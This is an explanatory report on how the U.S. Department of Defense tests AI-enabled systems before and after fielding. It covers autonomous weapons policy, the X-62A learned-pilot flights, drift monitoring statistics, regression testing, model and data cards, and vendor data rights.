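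### Arguing for the whole operational space

Testers must define the operational space and collect evidence across it. They must also develop "the rationale for system performance across the full space", which means explaining why the results should hold for combinations of conditions that nobody tested.

The two 2025 guidebooks help with this, though they offer advice to developmental testers and do not set rules for operational testers. In the guidebook on autonomous systems, the Department of Defense (2025) recommends assurance cases, in which engineers break a broad claim into smaller ones and attach evidence to each. For the drone detector, the broad claim is that analysts can rely on it in all its permitted conditions. The smaller claims might be that it finds 90 per cent of vehicles in each kind of weather, that no pair of conditions makes its performance collapse, that the compressed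 model behaves like the original, and that analysts notice the marks.

Setting out the argument like this shows where it is weak. If nobody has flown over crops in haze, the claim about pairs of conditions lacks evidence for that pair. The programme can run those flights, remove that combination from the defined use, or explain why results from haze over bare soil should carry over. The last option takes the least work, so reviewers should be most suspicious of it. The same guidebook also recommends adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the system fail, and testing in repeated rounds, which should reveal such gaps while the developer can still fix them.

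Under the manual, the CDAO issues guidance and methods, provides shared data platforms, and defines what programmes must show to demonstrate that they follow the ethical principles. It does not run the operational tests or approve the plans. Its assurance framework also uses claims and evidence.

### The reliable principle as a test requirement

The manual requires the test strategy to show how a system aligns with the five ethical principles. It also requires testers to evaluate all five during operational evaluation and use the results when they judge whether the system is effective and suitable (roughly, whether it does its job and whether troops can operate and maintain it).

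Testers can check whether a system meets the reliable principle by asking whether anyone has written down its uses, whether the test cases fall within those uses and cover them, and whether there is a plan to continue testing after fielding. If the only stated use is as vague as "helps analysts", they can report that as a deficiency.

Operational testers have a duty to evaluate the reliable principle, but how much force that duty has is less clear. Their evaluations only "inform" a judgement, so there is no pass mark, and a tester could note that a system's uses are vague and still call it effective. Testers also have no agreed way to score the principle. Since 2023 the CDAO and the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering have been jointly responsible for writing "concrete, testable requirements" for the principles, yet the 2025 guidebook on AI-enabled systems conceded that no well-established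 metrics existed. The duty is still better than none, because it requires someone independent to examine the system.

### Further tests for autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) adds requirements for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Under the department's definition, a weapon is autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can choose targets and attack them with no more input from an operator. Semi-autonomous weapons include homing missiles that engage only targets an operator has selected. The testing rules apply on every acquisition route, whether or not the programme is on the oversight list.

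Tests must provide sufficient confidence that a weapon works "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". An adaptive adversary changes tactics after seeing what works. Suppose a seeker finds 19 of 20 trucks on the first day of a trial. The team playing the enemy studies the results and covers its trucks with netting, and on the second day the seeker finds eight of 20. Commanders need to know about the drop to 40 per cent, which the two-day average of 68 per cent would obscure, and how quickly the programme can recover from it. The directive also requires tests to confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram the weapon's autonomy algorithms on new data.

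The usual formula for failure-free trials doesn't fit trials against an opposing team, because the team chooses each trial based on the last one. The results hold only for the countermeasures that the team thought of and could afford, but a test against passive targets would reveal even less about how the system would perform in a war.

Programmes can't excuse failures in testing as enemy action, because the directive's definition of failure includes decoys, jamming and other countermeasures. They also can't make a weapon look safe by having it never fire, because the department wants to reduce unintended engagements "while meeting mission objectives". A weapon must complete its attack within the time, area and other limits its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator for more input. Testers can check this by, for example, moving a target out of the permitted area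 during an attack.

Many autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Weapons that only defend a base, ship or vehicle against incoming attack under an operator's supervision are among the exceptions. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures change so much that it falls outside what the officials approved. This list resembles the Defense Innovation Board's "domain of use" more closely than anything in the reliable principle does. The Deputy Secretary can waive the senior reviews for urgent military need, but the waiver clause does not cover the separate testing rules.

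None of this would apply to the drone detector, because the directive does not cover unarmed aircraft or systems that are not weapons. That exclusion is becoming harder to defend as software helps choose more targets. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* discusses treating the whole "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system, which would require a new definition.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the department until 3 September to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security argued for tighter definitions. No new version seems to have become public by early December, so the January 2023 text is the latest known version. Congress could learn of a change before the public does. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute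 over Autonomous Weapon Systems* says the Secretary must notify the defence committees of any change within 30 days and explain the reasons.

Senator Ruben Gallego worried that a quick rewrite would shorten testing. In a letter to the Secretary a week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026) argued that enemies might manipulate hastily fielded weapons into killing civilians or friendly troops to get allies to restrict American access to their bases. On his argument, a weapon's failures do strategic harm beyond the immediate casualties, and an enemy has a motive to look for the rare failures that testing missed.

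Congress may set some of the testing rules by law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a defence bill that a Senate committee finished drafting in June. The bill would write the existing review process into law, set criteria for testing, and create a repository of failures and near misses. It would also make DOT&E responsible for ensuring that weapons work against adaptive adversaries. The House committee's version leaves more of the detail to the department, and Liang was uncertain whether the Senate provisions would get through Congress.

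### The learned pilot of the X-62A

Tests on the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that the Air Force modified for experiments, are among the best-known public examples of testing a learned system in stages. DARPA, the department's advanced research agency, used the plane to test software that had learned to dogfight, largely through reinforcement learning.

The work began in simulation. In August 2020, eight teams entered programs in a DARPA contest, and the winner, from a small company called Heron Systems, beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated combat. The result was impressive, but it overstated the software's ability because the simulator gave the program perfect information about its opponent's position, which no real sensor provides.

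Software pilots trained by machine learning first flew the real X-62A in December 2022, from Edwards Air Force Base in California. They fought simulated opponents with simulated weapons, so a mistake could not cause a collision with another aircraft. The testers reported no major problems but saw some differences from the simulation, which live testing is meant to find. In September 2023 the software flew against a real F-16 with a human pilot. The tests began with defensive manoeuvres, followed by offensive ones and then nose-to-nose passes, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could switch the software off. DARPA said they never needed to during the dogfights, but did not say who won.

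This was a careful way to approach a dangerous test, with each stage adding one or two new risks, but it supports only modest conclusions about reliability. DARPA counted 21 test flights and more than 100,000 changed lines of flight-critical software. If the software had never changed and each flight had been an independent trial without a failure, 21 flights would show only that the failure rate was below about 13 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Because the software kept changing, the flights don't support even that figure for the final version.

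The programme was research, so it stopped well short of the later steps in the process. No operational test agency tried the software with ordinary squadron pilots, and no official had to decide whether to field it. Manual 5000.101, published more than a year after the dogfights, excludes reinforcement learning, so its procedures would not cover a fielded successor that learned in the same way. An armed successor would still have to meet the directive's testing rules, but its testers would have much less guidance on how to meet them.

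### Proposals to improve the process

In March 2025 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) proposed changes to how these systems are developed and tested. CNAS (2025) called for a "technically grounded and dynamic framework" across the armed forces and argued that safety can't be the job of any single part of the acquisition or operational communities. Its most concrete proposal is for common, validated tools, which would spare small programmes from proving that their own simulators are realistic.

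However, a fault in a shared tool would affect every programme that relies on it. A common simulator that draws camouflage netting badly, for example, would leave them all with the same gap in their testing, whereas separate simulators would probably have different faults. Programmes could reduce this risk by checking the shared tool against their own live data, but that would reduce the savings.

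Shared responsibility may also make it harder for testers to fail a system they helped shape from the beginning. The present rules partly guard against this by keeping the independent dataset from the developer. It would also help if the people who write the final evaluation had not worked on the design.

Speed and money are probably the bigger obstacles. Gallego's letter quotes the June memorandum's aim of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and many people in the department see lengthy testing as one of those barriers. They have a point when an enemy changes its equipment every few weeks, because a weapon tested for a year would be approved for conditions that no longer exist. CNAS's proposals could make testing faster, since programmes with ready-made tools can start testing sooner and find faults earlier.

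But the tools need funding and staff who know how to use them. The department's 2026 budget request would cut DOT&E's proposed budget by two thirds, according to Liang. Terrill (2026) reported in August, in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, that the office had also removed all its public reports from its website. The Pentagon says the cuts will save money, but for AI they may just move the cost to the services' own test agencies, which would have to find the specialists and validate the simulators with less central help.

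## What does testing after fielding require?

The tests that inform a fielding decision cover one version of a system, with the users and conditions its testers expected. CDAO's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Test & Evaluation* (2022) gives two reasons to keep testing after fielding: nobody can test every operating condition in advance, and many AI systems, their surroundings and their uses continue to change. If the drone detector passed its tests in June, a commander who relies on it in December needs to know which of those results still hold.

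### Why a pass expires

Drift is the most familiar cause. The front moves north, the enemy repaints its trucks, or sand scratches the camera lens. Kapusta and colleagues count both changes in the input data and wear in sensors and materials as drift. The model itself is unchanged, so the June results still hold for June conditions, and testers need fresh labelled footage only from the new conditions.

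Retraining changes the model, so earlier test results cannot be assumed to hold. Testers need to rerun the cases that the previous version passed, which is called regression testing. They also need new cases to check whether the retraining fixed what it was meant to fix.

A change elsewhere in the system can cause an unchanged model to fail. For example, new video compression might save bandwidth by blurring small objects, including distant trucks. Testers then need to test the whole chain from camera to analyst. An easy first step is differential testing, which runs the same footage through the old and new chains and compares the results. If the analyst's display changes, though, analysts need to take part in the test.

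A new purpose is the hardest change to notice because the system itself stays the same. A short-staffed unit might start passing the detector's marks straight to the artillery. That use would need a new definition and new operational tests, but it wouldn't show up in logs of images or software versions. Someone has to ask the units how they are using the detector, and Kapusta and colleagues include operators' feedback in the information that programmes should collect.

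### What the testing manual requires

The Department of Defense's manual for operational testers divides the work after fielding among several people. The programme manager must plan how to keep the system current, consider whether it is feasible to supply new data for updating the model as missions change, and set the criteria that will trigger new tests. The test strategy must include a monitoring plan and identify the measures that testers will re-evaluate as sensors, data feeds and threats change.

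The test organizations must enable "timely detection of data drift". They must also support monitoring, such as automatic alerts, and the ability to return to an earlier version or a safer mode. Their plans must state when, how and how often the developer trains the models, and must track changes through versions of the models and data.

The manual does not specify how often to check a system or how much drift is too much. This is understandable in a document that covers so many kinds of system, but it means a programme could comply with criteria so loose that they never trigger a test. Useful criteria specify a measurement, a limit and an action. For the drone detector, they might read:

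> Testers score 200 randomly chosen frames a month. If 20 or more are wrong, they warn the analysts and investigate within a week. They rerun the regression tests after any change to the model, camera, video compression or display. They run new flight tests if intelligence reports a new kind of camouflage, or if a unit wants to use the marks for anything except guiding analysts. Every 12 months they repeat a small version of the original operational test, whatever the monitoring shows.

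The manual is also vague about who does the monitoring. The programme manager plans for it and the test organizations "support" it, but the unit in the field has the footage. The monthly count may not happen unless someone is clearly responsible for it. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that in a GAO survey of ten AI uses, three respondents were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the outputs.

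The manual's writers had little relevant research to draw on. In a 2023 survey for the Pentagon's operational test office, Freeman and colleagues reviewed more than 200 papers on testing AI and found that the academic literature concentrated on what amounts to developmental testing. Kapusta and colleagues' 2025 framework does have a phase for maintaining assurance after fielding. In that phase, programmes should track the model's performance, its environment and signs of drift, but they have to choose the methods themselves.

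### How quickly monitoring can detect a problem

The limit of 20 wrong frames comes from a standard calculation. Suppose the detector was wrong on 5 per cent of frames when it passed. A random sample of 200 frames should then contain about ten errors, but by luck it might contain seven one month and 13 the next. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation:

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*) = √(0.05 × 0.95 / 200) ≈ 1.54 percentage points

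A common rule sets the alarm line three standard errors above the expected rate. Here the line is about 9.6 per cent, so it takes at least 20 errors in a month to trigger the alarm. If the detector has not changed, that many errors will occur by chance in about one month in 375, so false alarms will be roughly 30 years apart.

However, the alarm is slow to detect modest declines. If the true error rate rises to 7 per cent, the detector makes 40 per cent more mistakes, but a typical sample still contains only 14. The count reaches the alarm threshold of 20 in about 7 per cent of months. The programme would wait 14 months on average for an alarm, with a 42 per cent chance of going a whole year without one.

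| Frames checked each month | Alarm line | Monthly chance of an alarm if true error is 7% | Monthly chance of an alarm if true error is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 9.6% | 7% | 53% |
| 500 | 7.9% | 21% | 94% |
| 1,000 | 7.1% | 47% | over 99% |
| 2,000 | 6.5% | 82% | over 99% |

A sample of 200 frames is therefore enough to catch a collapse but not a slow decline. Testers would need about 2,400 frames to have a 90 per cent chance of catching the rise to 7 per cent within a month. If each frame takes two minutes to check, that is 80 hours of work a month instead of about seven.

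One easier way to improve the odds is to set the line at two standard errors, so that 17 wrong frames would trigger the alarm. The alarm would then catch the rise to 7 per cent in 24 per cent of months, with a false alarm about every three and a half years. That seems a better trade-off if a false alarm takes only a few days to investigate.

Testers can also carry evidence over from month to month, as factories have done since the 1950s. Each month they add the number of errors to a running total and subtract 12, which is halfway between the ten errors they expect at a 5 per cent error rate and the 14 they expect at 7 per cent. They reset the total to zero if it falls below zero, and raise an alarm when it reaches 12. This would catch the rise in about six months on average, and false alarms would still be decades apart.

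### Why labels are scarce and late

These calculations assume that the frames are independent. If the 200 frames come from 20 flights, ten from each, and results within a flight have a correlation of 0.5, the 200 frames give only about as much information as 36 independent ones. An unchanged detector would then set off the 20-error alarm roughly one month in ten.

The frames analysts label also have to be a random sample, but analysts under pressure will tend to label the ones they can read easily. Suppose 20 per cent of a month's frames show snow, and the detector is wrong on 60 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the rest. Its true error rate is 16 per cent, but if analysts skip the snowy frames, they will measure a rate of about 5 per cent.

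Even a careful analyst may not know the right answer. If netting hides a truck from the detector, it may also hide the truck from an analyst watching the same video. A patrol or the capture of the position might reveal the truth weeks later, or it might never be known. Heavy fighting makes labelling harder still, because analysts have the least time for it just when the enemy is changing its methods fastest.

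Programmes can monitor some measures without labels, such as brightness, the share of frames with snow, and the number of marks an hour. Ten thousand unlabelled frames would easily show that snow had risen from 10 to 12 per cent of the footage. But such measures are hard to interpret. If the number of marks an hour halves, the enemy may have withdrawn or put up nets.

Measures that don't require labels are most useful for deciding which frames to label. If the share of snowy frames doubles, testers can have analysts label 20 of them that week. If the system's error rate on those frames is 60 per cent, it would get about 12 wrong, and testers would see the problem without a formal alarm threshold.

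### How retraining breaks things that used to work

Retraining a model on snowy images to fix a failure in snow can make it less accurate in the desert. A neural network uses the same adjustable values for every image, so changing them to reduce errors in snow also changes its calculations for desert images. If the new training images include few of desert, the retraining does little to correct any errors this causes there.

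An update can raise a detector's overall accuracy while making it worse in some conditions. Suppose the old version is right on 950 of 1,000 test images and the new one on 960. The new version could have fixed 40 of the old one's 50 mistakes and got 30 other images wrong that the old one got right. Suppose also that 100 of the test images show low sun, and the old version was right on 95 of them. If 25 of the 30 new mistakes are in this group and none of the 40 fixes are, accuracy in low sun falls from 95 to 70 per cent. An analyst who had learned to trust the detector at dawn would not see this drop in the overall score.

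Regression testing finds this because it compares the two versions image by image. It also helps separate real changes from chance. With 40 images fixed and 30 broken, the overall improvement could easily be chance, since 70 coin tosses produce a split at least that uneven more than a quarter of the time. But chance could not plausibly explain breaking 25 images in low sun and fixing none.

A programme can't reasonably require an updated model to get right every image the old one did, because training the same model twice on the same data can change a few answers. It can instead set limits according to the consequences of an error. For example, it might allow no new misses among vehicles that threaten troops, but accept a few among parked civilian cars.

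Most of this testing is cheap to automate, and the manual requires testers to use automation as far as possible. A computer can run thousands of stored images through a new model overnight. But stored images are much less useful after a change of camera, because they came from the old one. Retesting with a new sensor requires new flights, so it costs far more than retesting with a new model.

### Going back to an earlier version

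If a new version performs badly, restoring the old one may be the quickest remedy. The programme must have kept the old model and the software and settings it needs. It must also know that the old model works with the rest of the current system. If the camera changed along with the model, nobody has tested the old model with the new camera. Going back also restores the old version's faults, including the failure in snow that prompted the retraining.

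Version records make monitoring more sensitive too. Suppose half the drones have a new model with a 9 per cent error rate, while the rest have the old one at 5 per cent. The combined error rate is 7 per cent, which would trigger the alarm in only 7 per cent of months. If testers check 100 frames from each version separately, the smaller samples raise the alarm line for each to 11.5 per cent, but the chance of catching the new model in a given month still rises to about 19 per cent. Kapusta and colleagues recommend a process for verifying that every deployed system has the correct configuration, which would make this comparison possible.

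### Retesting weapons after a change

The Department of Defense's directive on autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons has firmer rules. After a weapon's initial operational tests, "any further changes" must undergo appropriate verification, validation and testing to ensure that critical safety features have not degraded. This testing must also identify new operating states (what the system is doing, such as searching, tracking or attacking). DOT&E can require further tests of each new or revised state, and changes in how the weapon moves between states may require new operational tests of the whole system.

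This scheme suits conventional software better than a retrained model. If an update lets a missile resume its search after abandoning an attack, engineers can see the new path in the design. Retraining might leave every state and path in place but change which objects the missile recognizes as tanks, so a tester who looked only for new states would find nothing to test. The broader rule about "any further changes" covers retraining, so the weapon would still need tests, but the directive gives less guidance on what they should include.

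Several small updates could also together require a new senior review, even if none would alone, because officials compare a modified weapon with the version they approved rather than with the version just before it. Programmes therefore need to keep the approved version and compare each new one with it.

Before fielding, officials must also verify that someone is monitoring for changes in the weapon's environment, data inputs and use that could contribute to failures. The pending rewrite of the directive could change any of these rules.

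### Systems that keep learning in use

A model that keeps learning in use, unlike a frozen one, may change after every flight. Suppose such a model completes 299 trials without a failure on 1 June and then updates itself 60 times during the month. By 30 June, the result describes a model that no longer exists. Repeating the full set after every update would take 17,940 trials, and the model would have changed again by the time testers finished one set. Kapusta and colleagues call this kind of learning "internal drift", an apt term because such learning affects the test evidence much as a change in the world does.

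A system can also get worse by learning from its own results. If analysts confirm or reject the detector's marks but never search the unmarked footage, the model gets no correction for the vehicles it missed. If it treats everything unmarked as background, it will learn to miss similar vehicles more often. An enemy could exploit this learning by leaving harmless trucks where analysts will repeatedly reject the marks, then attacking with the same type of truck.

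The directive has no separate rule for changes made by learning. On a plain reading, "any further changes" includes them, so a weapon that adjusted its own targeting model in flight would need testing after each adjustment. The directive doesn't forbid such a weapon, but it is hard to see how a programme could comply. The manual requires testers to characterize unexpected behaviour as a system learns, and to say whether models are trained during test events. If they are, the model may change between the start and end of a test.

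The most practical solution is to separate learning from use. A frozen model runs in the field while a copy learns from the same data elsewhere. The copy replaces the frozen model only after it passes the regression tests. This delays adaptation by days or weeks, but every version in the field has its own test results.

Another option is to limit what the system can learn. Suppose the drone detector scores each object from 0 to 1 and marks those above a threshold. It can adjust only that threshold, and only between 0.4 and 0.6. Raising the threshold can only remove marks, so the detector misses the most vehicles at 0.6 and makes the most false marks at 0.4. If it stays within the limit for missed vehicles at 0.6 and the limit for false marks at 0.4, it meets both limits on the same footage at every threshold in between. Testers therefore need to check only those two settings. This shortcut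 doesn't work for a network that can adjust millions of values at once.

### Limits in the field

Monitoring requires footage, and some systems can't send much of it. A ten-hour flight might produce 22.5 gigabytes of video. If jamming leaves a drone with only 100 kilobits a second to spare, sending all of it would take about three weeks. Sending 200 still images of half a megabyte each over the course of a month would take just over two hours in total. So monitoring is often feasible even when a drone can't send all its video, provided it can store the images until it has a chance to send them.

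The drone also needs a rule for choosing which images to keep. Developers want the images on which the model was least confident, since these are often the most useful for retraining. But testers need a random sample, because using only difficult images would make the error rate look much too high. A small computer with little storage can keep both sets if it labels them separately.

Some footage is lost with the drone. A one-way attack drone destroys any records it has not transmitted, and an enemy may shoot down a surveillance drone before it sends anything. If the detector performs worst near strong air defences, the surviving footage will come disproportionately from places where the detector works well.

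The developer's engineers may not be cleared to see the classified footage on which their model failed. The government could retrain the model itself if it has the trained model, the training data, and the rights to use both. The Department of Defense's manual requires programme managers to secure these for testing and to provide infrastructure for retraining. Alternatively, cleared engineers could work at a government site. If neither is possible, testers may be able to describe the failure in unclassified terms, such as "misses trucks under netting at low sun", so that the developer can stage or simulate similar scenes. This is slower and works only if someone has correctly identified the cause of the failure.

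The manual assigns these duties without providing money for them. Congress funds development and operations from separate accounts, so a programme that has finished development may have money to repair cameras but not to retrain a model. The best time to settle the price is probably before the first contract, when companies are still competing and the department can ask each to include monitoring, retraining and regression tests in its bid. If the department meets its 2026 target of deploying new commercial models within 30 days of their release, it will have time for automated tests but often not for a new round of flights with trained analysts.

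## How does the "traceable" principle support testing?

A tester who receives a model without any records can run it and count its mistakes, but can do little to explain them or judge how the model would perform under other conditions. The department's traceable principle is meant to supply the missing information. According to the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, the department will develop and deploy AI so that "relevant personnel possess an appropriate understanding" of the technology, its development and its operation, including "transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources and design procedures and documentation". Records are auditable if someone other than the developer can check them, so records that only cleared testers can read would seem to qualify.

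In its 2019 draft, the Defense Innovation Board said the department's "AI engineering discipline" should be advanced enough for "technical experts" to understand its systems. The adopted text applies to each capability and replaces the experts with "relevant personnel". This change fits the Board's argument elsewhere in its supporting document that commanders can answer for using a system only if they had enough information about how it behaves. With the drone detector, the analyst needs to know that it doesn't work in fog, and the commander needs to know which conditions the tests covered. The programme manager needs to know what data and rights the department has bought. The tester needs to know nearly everything, including how the developer chose and labelled the training images.

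However, "relevant" and "appropriate" are both open to interpretation. A programme could give its testers a two-page summary and claim that they had an appropriate understanding. The draft left less room for this, because experts would rarely accept a summary written to satisfy a commander.

### What testers can't do without records

Testers need the training data to tell which inputs are out of distribution and to choose the unfamiliar examples that the independent test dataset needs. Suppose the detector is right on 90 of 100 hazy frames. If it trained on thousands of hazy frames, that score measures its performance in familiar weather. If it trained on none, the same score is modest evidence that it can cope with unfamiliar weather.

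Without the training records, testers also can't rule out leakage, which occurs when test items end up in the training data. Suppose the detector finds 85 per cent of vehicles in fresh images and 99 per cent in images it trained on, and 400 of the 1,000 vehicles in a test are in leaked images. The detector finds 396 of those and 510 of the other 600, for a score of 90.6 per cent. It passes the 90 per cent requirement, although it would fail on fresh images alone. A tester with the training records could remove the leaked images and score the detector only on fresh ones.

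The simplest check for leakage uses hashes, short codes calculated from a file's contents. Identical files have identical hashes, so testers can compare the hashes of the training and test files without looking at any images. But changing a single pixel changes the hash, so this check misses resized copies and neighbouring video frames. To find those, testers need the images themselves, or at least records of when and where each recording was made. Dates can also rule out leakage. If the developer finished training a version in March, that version cannot have been trained on footage that testers filmed in April.

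Testers need version records to repeat a result. Suppose the detector finds 93 per cent of the vehicles in a set of footage in June, but only 88 per cent in the same footage in September. The records might show that someone had raised the minimum score for marking an object from 0.5 to 0.6, or that new video software had shrunk the images. Without these records, the tester can't tell whether the model got worse or someone changed a setting. The Department of Defense's manual tells testers to seek access, through the contract, to the developer's configuration management network, where engineers track versions.

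Diagnosing a failure in the field requires logs. Suppose a patrol discovers that a truck drove under the drone and nobody reported it. Several things could have gone wrong, and each needs a different fix.

| What the log shows | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| No video arrived for three minutes | Radio link | Test the link under jamming |
| Video arrived; the truck scored 0.03 | The model did not recognize it | Collect similar images and retrain |
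| The truck scored 0.48; the threshold was 0.50 | A near miss | Review the threshold |
| The display showed a mark; the analyst did not respond | Workload or display | Test with analysts at a realistic pace |

These logs don't need much space. If the detector checks one frame a second and records ten objects per frame at 50 bytes each, a ten-hour flight produces 18 megabytes. A drone with 100 kilobits a second of spare bandwidth could send that in 24 minutes. But the scores alone won't show why the truck scored 0.03, so the drone should also keep some images. The Defense Innovation Board foresaw this problem for small systems near the front and suggested research on how to balance limited storage against the need for reviews after a deployment.

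A system that keeps learning in use needs a different kind of record, because nobody can trace all the data it has learned from. The Board suggested automatically testing such systems with hypothetical cases to look for bias, brittleness and distribution shift. For example, a programme could run the same 500 stored images through the system every week and save the answers. Comparing the answers would show when the system's behaviour changed, but probably not which new data caused the change.

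### Datasheets, model cards and data cards

Much of this information fits in short standard documents. In a paper first circulated in 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets, modelled on those that accompany electronic components. The Defense Innovation Board recommended them a year later and noted that Microsoft, Google and IBM had begun pilot projects. In the Board's description, a dataset's creators record their assumptions, the kinds of data, the population they sampled and the period of collection. They also explain how they cleaned and labelled the data, when people should stop using it, and which uses they did and did not intend.

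Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed a similar document for trained models, the model card, in 2019. The Department of Defense's manual defines it as a short document that reports how a model performed under various relevant conditions, how its makers measured that performance, and the context in which they intend the model to be used. The manual defines a data card as similar to a datasheet, but with more emphasis on explaining the decisions that shaped the data, such as how people annotated it. If annotators skipped any truck that was more than half hidden, for example, a tester needs to know, because the detector has probably learned to skip them too.

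The manual is slightly inconsistent about whether programmes must produce these cards. Its section on data management calls for model and data cards "as necessary", but its section on planning says the test strategy "must" include both. It is safer to treat them as compulsory, since the planning section is more specific. Test plans must also describe how the training data relate to the test data, including differences in origin and in the conditions they cover, and identify which data are real and which are synthetic.

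### A model card for the drone detector

A short card for the drone detector might look like this, with invented figures:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | 2.3, frozen; training ended 1 March |
| Intended use | Marks cars, trucks and armoured vehicles in live colour video from one model of camera, to help a trained analyst decide where to look |
| Uses to avoid | Selecting targets from the marks alone; any other camera |
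| Conditions | Plains or rolling hills; bare soil, grass or crops; daylight or low sun; clear, haze or dust; 500–3,000 m altitude, with the ground within 4 km |
| Training data | 120,000 labelled frames from 400 recordings, all real |
| Recordings by season | Spring 140; summer 180; autumn 80; winter: *no entry* |
| Test results | Finds 93% of vehicles, with seven false marks an hour |
| Known weaknesses | Vehicles near the 4 km limit; vehicles behind trees |

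The seasons add up to 400, so the blank almost certainly means there is no winter footage. A tester should still ask, because a blank can also mean that nobody wrote down the season.

This gap matters even though the detector's defined use excludes snow, because the definition still allows use in winter. A clear January day with low sun over bare, frozen soil meets every permitted condition, but the detector was never trained on images of frost, bare hedges or vehicles in winter paint. The original test plan might have covered every permitted pair of conditions in July and still missed this problem.

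The tester can now add winter flights without snow, which count towards the pass mark. These should cover about 240 vehicles, as in any test of the 90 per cent requirement. The plan also needs some flights over snow, to check that the detector withdraws its marks. Patchy snow is the most important case, since the software may not recognize it as snow.

If it is already April, the programme will have to wait eight months or find winter footage from the same camera elsewhere. It could also limit the defined use to April to October and field the detector now. That would be reasonable if commanders knew about the limit, and the programme could remove it after the winter tests. Because one line on the card was blank, the programme has to change its test plan, its schedule and possibly the defined use.

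### Logs as evidence of off-label use

The Defense Innovation Board recommended logging who had access to a system and, for some systems, recording each use and its purpose. It saw these records as a way to reduce the harm from off-label use, which is any use outside the defined one, and to reinforce human responsibility.

Some off-label use is easy to find in a log, such as flights at 4,000 metres or after sunset, which are outside the detector's conditions. Misuse of the marks takes more inference. An analyst who spends 20 seconds on each mark can confirm at most 180 an hour, so if the log shows 600 confirmations in an hour from one account, the analyst can't be checking them properly.

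The user may also be another program. The Board warned of "undeclared consumers", systems that use another system's output without the knowledge of that system's owners. If a targeting program starts reading the detector's marks, a false mark could have far worse consequences than the testers assumed. A log of which programs request the marks would reveal the connection.

But logs don't record an analyst reading coordinates over the radio, and if the software makes users state their purpose, those in a hurry will pick whatever option lets them continue. Programmes therefore still have to ask users how they use the system. Off-label use can also indicate a real need. If a unit keeps flying the detector by moonlight, the programme should probably test that condition next.

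### Trade secrets and data rights

Programme managers have to secure the developer's data and models for testers, along with the data rights, which determine how the government may use them. Companies have strong reasons to resist, because their data and training methods are much of what they have to sell and a detailed list of sources could help someone sue them for copyright infringement. Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion in 2025.

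Developers of large general-purpose models disclose little about them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41, and training data was one of the most opaque topics. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the evaluations it reported, so outsiders can't rule out leakage of test data into training. Stanford CRFM's summary of the results, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), adds that six companies, including OpenAI and Google, scored zero on information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture.

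The fall in the average probably overstates the decline in disclosure, because Wan and colleagues made some criteria stricter and kept only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged. But some companies did disclose less. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* reports that Meta released no technical report for its Llama 4 model and that Google released the model card for Gemini 2.5 late.

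The index measures what companies publish, and a large customer can negotiate for more. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses earned around five times as many points as the rest on the resources behind their models, which include training data. IBM scored 95 overall. So a commercial developer can disclose a great deal if it wants to, perhaps because its customers ask. Publishing the model itself does not replace this disclosure. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek publish theirs, which lets testers run and inspect them, but all three scored in the bottom half of the index.

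Government buyers have struggled to secure these rights. In interviews for GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), officials at all five agencies, including the Defense Department, called data ownership and intellectual property a challenge. The Maven team at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency held a two-day summit on data rights with its lawyers and contracting staff, and afterwards still wanted more training on the contract clauses. Smaller AI programmes probably need even more help, since Maven is one of the department's most prominent.

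Agencies also often buy AI as a service, where the vendor runs the system and supplies its outputs. GAO found that this can often be the better approach, because AI needs continuing attention. But it makes traceability harder, since the vendor holds the model and may update it between tests unless the contract prevents this. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) told GAO that they had used an existing contract to save time, but could not require the vendor to do further testing after the award.

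The department has similar problems with ordinary weapons. GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2025) examined five programmes, including the F-35 fighter and the Virginia-class submarine. None of the programmes that had completed an intellectual property strategy had included everything the department's policy required. A statute gives the department unlimited rights in data for operation, maintenance, installation and training, but it excludes detailed manufacturing or process data. The review did not cover AI, but the instructions for training a model look more like manufacturing process data than a repair manual, so testers probably shouldn't rely on the statute to get them.

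The department can sometimes avoid the dispute. A developer that won't hand over its images might provide their hashes, or let cleared testers inspect the images at its own site. The department can also supply the training footage itself and keep the rights to it. Some officials GAO interviewed thought the government should prioritize owning data over acquiring algorithms. Supplying the footage would work well for the drone detector, since military drones shot it, but less well if the developer started from a model that another company had trained on undisclosed images from the web, as is common in computer vision.

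### Records that are complete but wrong

A data card can mislead even when every field is filled in. Suppose the developer labelled each recording's weather using data from the nearest weather station, 40 kilometres away. The card might list 60 hazy recordings when only 20 contain haze, and a tester who relied on it would think the detector had been trained on more haze than it had.

Testers can catch many such errors by checking a random sample of entries against the images. If one entry in 20 is wrong, a sample of 59 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one error. Checking a sample takes a few hours for one dataset, but programmes may receive far more material than they can check. The weapon programmes that GAO reviewed each received thousands of data items and struggled to check that they were complete and accurate. GAO recommended that the department assess software tools that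 might help. As of September 2026 the department had not finished that assessment, and it said its team of intellectual property specialists lacked the resources for a technical analysis.

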